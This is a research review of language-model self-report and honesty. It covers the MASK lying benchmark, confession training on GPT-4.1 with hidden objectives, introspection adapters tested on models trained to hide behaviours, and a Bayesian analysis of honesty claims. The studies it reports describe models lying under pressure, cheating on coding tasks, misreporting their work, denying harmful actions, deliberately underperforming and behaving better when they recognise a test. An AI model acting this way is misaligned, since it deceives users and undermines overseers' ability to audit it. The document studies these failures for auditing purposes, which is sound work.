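Each fine-tuned model had a single policy for every situation, which came from its most recent training. Ordinary caution varies with the stakes, the topic and who benefits, and post-training has also taught the model how to describe itself. Any of these differences could explain the gap in accuracy, and researchers have tested some more than others.

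The best evidence concerns whether a model behaves the same way in every context. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks when a trigger appeared in its instructions and to avoid them otherwise. The model followed this policy almost perfectly on new examples but couldn't report it, and it answered questions about the trigger less accurately than the original model did. This evidence is limited because Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task, and because reporting that a trigger exists is different from reporting how often one takes risks.

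Risk-taking that nobody has trained into a model seems less closely connected to what the model says about itself. Kocielnik and colleagues compared a model's internal activity in card-game situations where it would take more risk with its activity where it would take less. Adding the difference to the model's activity changed its gambling in all 16 tests, but typically affected its questionnaire answers no more than a random change did. Only 7% of the effect on behavior carried over to a second gambling task. The patterns behind these choices therefore appear specific to the game, whereas the training used by Betley and colleagues covered many kinds of choice. That variety, rather than the training itself, may have connected behavior to self-report.

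The evidence on recency concerns harmfulness rather than caution. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful on unrelated subjects too. After further training on the correct answers, measured harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14.

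The self-ratings thus changed more than the behavior, mainly in the two smaller models. After similar training on insecure and then secure code, measured and self-rated harm were almost equal (0.24 and 0.23). Part of the gap in the trivia models may come from the scoring, which used only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. The experiment can't show whether the self-reports followed the latest training or whether the second round restored the models' original description of themselves as harmless, though either may explain the result.

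None of these studies tests whether a trained self-description blocks an accurate report. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model to describe itself as careful, then train both on the same risky choices. If the first copy still called itself careful while taking as many risks as the second, the trained self-description would be what blocked an accurate report. A second test could train models to take risks in, say, 30% or 70% of varied situations, without a trigger, and then ask them how often they take risks.

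## Honesty

A model is honest if it doesn't state what it represents as false, and accurate if what it states is true. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and tells a user so, is honest but inaccurate. A model that has learned that the capital is Canberra but writes "Sydney" because its instructions favor that answer is lying. A model that has learned "Sydney" but writes "Canberra" under pressure is also lying, although its answer is accurate.

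Honesty also differs from calibrated confidence and from willingness to admit a fault afterward. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports being 70% sure, but it might still write a false press release on request. A model that readily admits a lie when questioned has still lied, and most users never ask whether it did.

### How MASK measures lying

Studies of people's moral character lack a good measure of lying, but researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly, with and without pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used this to separate honesty from accuracy. Their 1,500 examples each concern a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example goes through three steps:

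1. The model responds to a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.
2. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions to check that its answers are consistent.
3. Another model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them.

A response counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer. If the model dodges the question, or has no consistent neutral answer, the example doesn't count as a lie. The honesty score is

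honesty score = 1 − (lies / all examples).

A model that tells the truth in 40 of 100 examples, evades in 30 and lies in 30 therefore scores 70%. This scoring matters because evasion and missing beliefs account for about 25–35% of responses across models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in only 26.6% of examples, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%.

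When honesty was measured separately from accuracy across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from contradicting them.

The method assumes that models answer honestly when nobody gives them a reason to lie. A model that told the same lie in both settings would look honest. This is unlikely for a question about a poverty statistic, but it would be a serious problem for a question about the model's own misconduct.

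MASK also misses some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model may lie about something other than the claim under test. When another model read the full transcripts, it often found lies in responses that MASK had labeled honest. The paper still says the benchmark is suitable for comparing models, since such errors should not hide large differences between them.

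MASK counts only false statements, so it doesn't measure what a model leaves unsaid. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### Recent scores

The following scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard and from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses the published examples.

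| Model | Honesty score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | Published |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% | Unpublished |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | Published |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | Published |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.9% | Unpublished |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% | Unpublished |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6% | Unpublished |

Published honesty scores don't always use the same formula. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines its score as the proportion of honest responses, which would give no credit for evasion. On that measure, Meta's Code World Model scored around 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

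Newer models don't always score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower MASK score for it than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. The model more often followed instructions to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it recognized that the claim was false but judged that the request would do little harm.

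A model that rarely lies under pressure may still describe its own work dishonestly. Sonnet 4.6 avoided lying in 89.1% of the MASK examples, but 65.2% of its summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). A high MASK score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at deceiving. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high MASK scores but won about as often as the average model when they played the imposter in a game of deception, though the comparison covered only 12 models.

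Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative experiments that added one line to a coding task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). Cheating on a task isn't the same as lying, but a model that cheats less when it recognizes a test could also lie less.

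Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

### Why a claim to be honest is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it is honest would be much easier than running MASK. The circularity argument holds that the answer would reveal almost nothing. It has four premises:

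1. A report about one's own honesty is itself a statement that one can make honestly or dishonestly.
2. An honest model that knows its own habits will usually say that it is honest.
3. A dishonest model will usually say the same. It may be lying again, it may not know how often it lies, or post-training may have taught it to describe itself that way.
4. An answer is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest models give it more often than dishonest ones.

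If all four are true, a claim to be honest barely separates the two kinds of model.

Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, makes the argument precise:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of models are honest by some agreed standard, and that 98% of honest models and 95% of dishonest ones say they are honest. Out of 1,000 models, 588 would be honest and say so, and 380 would be dishonest but say they are honest. A model that says it is honest would therefore have a 60.7% chance (588 / 968) of being honest, less than one percentage point above the 60% for all models.

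The result depends mainly on how often dishonest models make the claim. The next table keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Dishonest models that claim to be honest | Probability of honesty after a claim | Probability of honesty after an admission of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.7% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 93.6% | 3.2% |

An admission of dishonesty is informative even when 95% of dishonest models claim to be honest. It lowers the probability that a model is honest from 60% to 37.5%, although only 32 of the 1,000 models make one. An auditor should therefore take an admission more seriously than a claim of honesty, but not treat it as proof.

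Asking a model repeatedly whether it is honest helps little, because its answers all come from the same training. Ten claims of honesty would raise the probability that the model is honest to 67% if they were independent, but the last nine may add nothing.

A model's doubt about its own reports is evidence of honesty only if honest models express such doubt more often than dishonest ones. In interviews about their circumstances, Claude Opus 5 warned Anthropic that training had shaped its self-reports, and Mythos 5.1 raised the validity of its self-reports more often than any other concern. These doubts are reasonable, but models can learn to express them just as they can learn to claim honesty.

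### When honesty depends on the setting

Models can be honest in some situations and dishonest in others, but the argument treats honesty as a single trait, so that a model that lies in one place can't be trusted in another. Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than its recent predecessors, but in Anthropic's automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, it misled users somewhat less than earlier models and less often falsely claimed to have finished a task. Its willingness to write a conspiracy theory when instructed doesn't mean it would lie to a user who asked whether it ever does so.

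If models lie mainly when instructed to, they might honestly answer a neutral question about lying. But an accurate answer also requires knowing how often they lie, and models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted their own rates of lying on MASK poorly.

Less direct questions may separate models better. Ren and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and ten dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect from a client. From these choices they calculated how much more each model valued the honest acts:

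ΔU = average value of honest acts − average value of dishonest acts.

Models with a higher ΔU lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52 across all examples, and stronger across those where the model had a consistent belief. A model's choices show how strongly it values honesty compared with other things, and models can differ in this even though almost any model would say that it values honesty.

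This is the best evidence here that models' stated preferences about honesty can correctly rank them by how often they lie. It doesn't show that models know how often they lie, because the same training could make a model both prefer honest acts and lie less. The researchers also left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to rank, and users can't learn from a ranking how often any particular model will lie.

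### Confidence can be checked against the answers

A model's reported confidence avoids the circularity because it can be checked against something outside the model. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, anyone with the answer key can count how many are right.

The scoring rule can also make honest reporting the best policy. Suppose a model represents its answer as having a probability p of being correct, but reports a confidence of c. The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

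p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the model does best by reporting c = p. Researchers can't apply such a rule to the question "Are you honest?" until they measure how often the model lies.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was correct. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer could partly do this on new kinds of task, but with poorer calibration.

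More recent tests score how a model acts when it is uncertain. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

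Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, an earlier model, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The extra answers therefore seem to have been right only about half the time, and at that rate guessing does not raise the net score.

Calibration also varies between models, as it did in Gondil's study of refusals. Good results on calibration tests, including the "honesty" task that Kocielnik and colleagues used, are evidence that a model can report its uncertainty, but they don't establish that it will say what it believes when pressured.

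### Admitting a particular lie

Asking a model whether it lied in one response is narrower than asking whether it is honest in general, and the model can reread what it wrote. Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o the MASK pressure prompts, then asked whether it had lied, using a follow-up that removed the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned role. Its answers matched MASK's labels for 83.6% of the responses labeled as honest or as lies.

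GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples. If 25–35% were evasive or showed no belief, lies made up roughly 60–70% of the rest, so a model that always admitted to lying would have been right about that often. GPT-4o's accuracy of 83.6% is clearly better, so its admissions did distinguish lies from honest answers. This doesn't demonstrate privileged access, though, because another model reading the same conversation might have done as well.

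Other models admit less. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied harmful actions when questioned about them. A false account can also mislead the person checking it. When a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's coding solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader because of how the model described its work. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code.

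### Training a model to confess

Li and colleagues tested whether training could make a model's denials more informative. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which a user asked a school-level question, received an answer, and then asked whether it was true. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. The model learned to give the wrong answers and then admit they were false.

The model then worked through much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In some runs, its instructions were to pursue a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and to keep that objective secret. Control runs had no hidden objective. Afterward, the model had to choose between two statements about whether it had hidden goals.

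They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true:

F1 = 2 × true admissions / (2 × true admissions + false admissions + false denials).

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so it scored 0. After training, it averaged 0.98 across four tasks and falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1% of control cases. When questioned further, it revealed 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

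These rates show how training can weaken the third premise of the circularity argument. With equal numbers of hidden and control runs, an F1 of 0.98 means the trained model admits about 96–97% of hidden objectives. Suppose an auditor gives a 60% chance that a model has no hidden objective. A denial from the trained model would raise this to about 97–98%, while a denial from the original model would leave it at 60%, assuming the original model also denies having a hidden objective when it has none.

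Admissions are less conclusive when hidden objectives are rare. If one agent in 1,000 had a hidden objective and confessed to it, and 1% of the others falsely confessed, about 9% of confessions would be true. Li and colleagues used 20 control transcripts per task and repeated each question ten times, which is too few independent runs to distinguish a false-confession rate of 1% from 0.1%.

Two variations suggest that the model learned something more general than admitting factual errors. One used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model was trained to call its wrong answers false, although it treated them as true. Training it to report what it believed restored much of the benefit, even though those reports were inaccurate. The benefit therefore depended more on honesty than on accuracy.

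In the other variation, the researchers placed wrong answers in the conversation and trained the model to admit them, without training it to give wrong answers itself. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. Li and colleagues suggest that first learning to give false answers made the model less truthful about them, so learning to admit them required a larger change.

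The trained model still disclosed less when asked whether its behavior could cause harm than when asked about hidden goals. One possible reason is that some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't plainly harmful. The researchers also suspect that post-training makes models less likely to call themselves harmful. If so, even a model trained to confess reports less accurately when the question uses a more value-laden word, such as "harm".

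Some of the confessions may reflect disobedience as well as honesty. To confess, the model had to break an instruction to keep its objective secret, and training made it less likely to follow system instructions when they conflicted with user instructions (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. The model was still just as able to carry out its hidden objectives after the training.

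The largest limitation is that every hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by repeating them. The model admitted having an objective whether or not it had achieved it. A model has no such text to repeat for a tendency acquired in training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue an objective acquired that way without being able to describe it.

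## Training a model to report its dispositions

Models may describe themselves badly because of some fixed limit on the information they have about themselves, or just because nobody trains them to do it well. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. If lack of training is the problem, rewarding accurate self-reports should improve them. Several groups have tried this, and most got better reports, at least on questions like the ones they trained on.

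### Stating hidden preferences

A report about why a model makes its choices is hard to check, because nobody knows the true reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving models preferences that the researchers had made up. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

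score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where w is a weight and a is the option's value on that attribute. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.2 would get 72 − 8 = 64 points from those two attributes.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The researchers then had the models make 5,000 new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. Those weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the answers matched the weights in use.

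| Model answering the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost no help, as one would expect with random weights. For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. In similar studies of people, the highest correlation between reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

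Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on a character's choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights without examining how they choose. The same may be true of the models that Betley and colleagues trained to take risks. For someone who only wants accurate reports, whether the models introspect matters less than whether the training also works for preferences that researchers did not train into them.

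### Rewarding correct predictions

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own responses. Some asked whether an edit to a prompt would change the answer, and others asked which part of a prompt mattered most. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 received a word problem about a jigsaw puzzle, with a request to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model predicted that removing this request would change its answer the most, but it was less deferential than it predicted. It had ignored the request in all five samples, so removing it changed nothing, while removing the instruction to answer in hours changed the answer every time.

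When a question asks for a probability, the score is one minus the squared error. A poor prediction can still score well. Opus 4.7 put its chance of matching the official answer to one question at 60%, matched it in none of five attempts, and still scored 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which for probabilities always gives the average, and call the difference the model's skill. Suppose a model always gets four out of five questions right and the fifth wrong. A dummy that predicts 80% every time has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so it scores 0.84. If the model's own predictions also scored 0.84, its skill would be zero.

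The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. To improve on this, Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller models with reinforcement learning. They edited prompts from about 100 datasets, ran each model to see what effect the edits had, and rewarded it for predicting that effect, with a bonus for correct formatting. Training on all the question types together raised the average skill of all three models.

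The gains were modest, and some came from formatting. Qwen3-8B's skill rose from 0.108 to 0.120. The benchmark gives an unreadable answer the worst possible score, so a model can raise its score just by following the required format. Better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement, but only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

Reinforcement learning also worked better than training models to imitate correct answers. After Llama was trained to imitate correct answers to one kind of question, its average skill across all nine kinds fell from −0.007 to −0.069, partly because it produced gibberish when the format changed. The best reinforcement learning run on the same kind of question raised the average to 0.070. Plunkett and colleagues succeeded with imitation, but their training and test questions had the same format.

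Even after training, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although Qwen and GPT-OSS each had an advantage in predicting their own. On questions about how often an edit would change Qwen's answer, Qwen scored 0.129 and GPT-OSS scored 0.067. On the same questions about GPT-OSS, GPT-OSS scored 0.125 and Qwen scored 0.085. One likely reason models often predict other models well is that the prompt contains most of the necessary information. For example, a false remark in an arithmetic problem tends to mislead many models, so a model that can judge how misleading the remark is can predict others as well as itself.

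### One add-on for many models

The methods so far train one model at a time. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained a single add-on that makes many related models describe what they have learned. The add-on is an adapter, a small set of extra connection strengths that researchers can attach to a model without altering the original ones. Their method has four steps:

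1. Make many copies of one model, here mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and train each copy to behave in a particular way. One copy introduced mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and another always recommended the cheapest home.
2. Attach the same adapter to every copy and train only the adapter, so that each copy describes its own behavior when asked.
3. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.
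4. Attach it to a new copy whose behavior it has never had to describe, and ask that copy about itself.

The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories, but their main adapter used only six of them. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests, and not to disclose them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internal activity.

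Those figures measure how often the agent succeeded, not how accurate each self-report was. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behavior correctly at least once, but an auditor wouldn't know which of their many answers to believe. The adapter also worked on some very different models. Nine had learned to answer harmful requests written in code, and a program that summarized their answers identified this behavior in 57.8% of attempts. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never stated the goal behind them.

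The adapter's main weakness is that it produces false reports. It often made models with none of the behaviors used in training claim one anyway, especially the original Llama. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that deliberately underperform. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform.

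If 100 of 1,000 models deliberately underperformed and an auditor asked each model one question, about 33 of the 100 would say they underperform deliberately, but so would about 142 of the other 900. Only 19% of these claims would come from models that do underperform. Asking many questions would help if the false-claim rate were the same for every model, but the researchers had no harmless Llama models on which to check this. The models that correctly said they underperform also got the details wrong, typically describing failure on some subject unless the user gave a password, as in the adapter's training examples.

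On Qwen3-14B, even an adapter limited to a single layer and the simplest possible form did 69% as well as the full version. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already contain the information and need only a small adjustment to report it. This may be less true of ordinary dispositions. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning for risk in effect added one fixed pattern to a model's activity. An adapter could learn to detect such a pattern much more easily than a tendency spread across many situations.

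### Explanations that follow a change in behavior

All these methods use training answers that describe a model at one moment, and its behavior may change afterward. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a trained model's explanations can follow such changes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B on three tasks:

- answering exam questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A"
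- judging who was at fault in a personal conflict, told from the user's point of view or as someone else's story
- answering or refusing requests from users in different roles, such as a teacher

The first two tasks measure sycophancy. For each prompt, the model had to state whether its response would change without the hint, framing or role, and what the new response would be. The correct answers came from running the original model with and without that cue. With a few examples but no training, Qwen gave fully correct explanations only 14–18% of the time.

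Training on explanations also changed the model's behavior, so the training answers became partly out of date. Guo and colleagues looked at the cases where the original and trained models behaved differently. The trained model's explanations matched its own current behavior in 79% of these cases for hints, 82% for conflicts and 63% for refusals, even though training gave it no information about its new behavior.

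This happened only when the researchers also discouraged the behavior itself from changing. Training minimized

error in explanations + λ × change in behavior,

where λ sets how heavily changes count. With λ at zero, the result reversed, and the explanations fit the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues propose that the condition is agreement between the training explanations and the model's current behavior throughout training. To test this, they kept rewriting the explanations so that a chosen share matched what the model currently did. Explanations followed current behavior when at least 70% matched, but both kinds of accuracy collapsed at 60% or below.

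The 70% threshold doesn't always hold. When the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behavior, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, Qwen's explanations still fit its own behavior best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The threshold came from a test with larger training steps, which the researchers used because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual step size. Larger steps also made behavior drift further, but the explanations fit the model's current behavior by a wider margin. Small adapters limited the drift but didn't produce the effect. Guo and colleagues accept that agreement only partly explains it.

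To check whether the new behavior was simply easier to explain, they also trained a second copy of Qwen to imitate the trained model and explain its behavior. Its explanations were right 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points below the trained model's own. This is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison between unrelated models, because both copies started out identical and learned from the same kind of data.

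The trained model seems to use some of the same internal processing for answers and explanations. When Guo and colleagues swapped parts of its activity between prompts, the effects on its answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 before training. The model could also explain behavior it learned separately. While training it to explain its answers to real questions, they taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time.

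Each of these explanations concerns one prompt. A developer could estimate how often a model follows hints by collecting its explanations for many prompts and counting how often it reports following one, but they could also run the same prompts and count how often its answers follow the hint. The training would save more work if the model could then describe its overall tendency, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

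### When training changes the behavior being reported

The most direct way to teach a model about one of its tendencies is to measure the tendency and train the model to report the result. But the same weights produce both the report and the behavior, so this training can also change the behavior. Suppose a model abandons 40% of its correct answers when a user objects, and training it to report any figure lowers that rate by ten percentage points. If a developer trains it to report 40%, it will then abandon only 30%, so its report will describe the model as it was before training.

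The developer can measure the new rate and train again, either starting over from the original model or continuing with the trained one.

| Round | Start over: figure taught | Start over: rate afterward | Continue: figure taught | Continue: rate afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Starting over gives a correct report in the second round, while continuing leaves it ten points too high every time. In practice, the figure taught may also influence behavior, since a model that learns to call itself independent may become more so. Let d be the number of points by which the rate moves for each point of change in the figure taught. If the developer starts over each time, the error after round n is

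error = 10 × dⁿ⁻¹.

With d = 0.25, the errors are 10, 2.5 and 0.6 points. If d is 1 or more, further rounds never reduce the error.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of such training on four models. They measured each model's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, using yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. For each category, they calculated how much more often the model endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They trained the models to report how often they answered "yes" to groups of sample questions, and tested them on 40 categories left out of training. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured values.

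| Model | Before training | After training, with new behavior | After training, with old behavior | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting their own tendency. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its behavior before training, but only Qwen's predictions correlate more strongly with its old behavior than with its new behavior. Llama's predictions correlate more strongly with its new behavior, much as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The correlations don't rule out an outdated report from Llama, though, because such a report could rank the categories correctly even if every figure was too high.

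Training can also make a model easier to predict by making it more typical. On the DiscrimEval test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41 after training. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, although those models hadn't changed. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that could reflect knowledge specific to Gemma. For Llama, the same subtraction reduces the gain from 0.22 to 0.09.

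Measuring a model's behavior again during training isn't always worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues tried updating the correct answers as their models changed and found no benefit, probably because their adapters changed behavior too little to matter. Another option is to penalize changes in behavior, as Guo and colleagues did. This hasn't been shown to work for reports of overall rates, but a developer could add the penalty to Blandfort and Pawar's training and measure both the reports and the behavior afterward.

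### Giving the model its record instead

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the model unchanged and showing it a record of its measured behavior. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the benefit of the record varied by behavior. The correlation between predicted and measured rates rose from 0.03 to 0.38 for abandoning correct answers and from 0.02 to 0.44 for reward hacking, but stayed slightly negative for demographic bias.

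Other models can use a record to predict a model's behavior about as well as that model can. But Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, was much better than the models themselves at predicting lies under pressure (0.66, compared with 0.21). A developer with a record should give it to another model, especially to predict that behavior.

Someone also has to measure the model's behavior to produce the record, and an update to the model can make it outdated. The developer can look up the rate for situations the record covers, so the model's interpretation of the record is useful only for situations nobody has measured, where the correlations are still moderate. Reading the record could also influence what the model does next, as answering a questionnaire did in Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy test, so it is safer to ask for the report in a separate conversation.

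### Implanted and natural dispositions

Much of the best evidence for training models to report their dispositions concerns dispositions that researchers implanted. But a company that wants to know how deferential or cautious its assistant is needs reports about dispositions that came from ordinary training.

Training models to report implanted preferences also made them better at reporting preferences that hadn't been implanted. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by having the models make choices as 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. They hadn't taught the models these characters' preferences, so the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would like. The training raised the correlation between stated and actual preference weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

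It is less clear that these reports contain self-specific knowledge. In the earlier experiments, the model couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense because they were random, but common sense probably shaped these preferences. Most models may agree about what a character such as Jean Valjean would choose, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether another model could state GPT-4o's weights equally well. The weights also describe how a model imagines someone else's choices, which is different from how it treats its users.

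Introspection adapters did worse on behavior that was already present when they were trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviors, adding each one either before or after they trained the adapter. The models reported the behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after, but in only 8% and 10% when they were added before. Both behaviors were implanted, so the test doesn't show that an adapter can reveal a natural disposition. The adapter learns mainly to describe how a copy differs from the original model. It could therefore help a developer check an update for unexpected changes, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update, but it is less suited to describing the original model.

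The models in both Guo and colleagues' study and Blandfort and Pawar's reported natural behavior. Qwen already followed hints and refused requests before the study's training, and nobody had implanted the tendency to answer "yes" in Blandfort and Pawar's models. In both studies, the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Blandfort and Pawar looked for wider benefits but found no consistent ones. After training on "yes" rates, the correlation between reported and measured sycophancy rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek, but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from 0 to −0.24 for Llama.

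Models therefore report their dispositions inaccurately at least partly because they haven't been trained to report them. Training can teach a model to report a natural tendency when researchers can measure that tendency and ask about it in much the same way as in training. None of the studies reviewed here has taught a model to report its ordinary deference, caution or honesty by training it to report other traits. Developers would need this kind of generalization for behavior that is hard to measure. An experiment could train several models to report many measured dispositions, leave those three out, and then test whether each model's reports predict its own behavior better than the other models' reports do.
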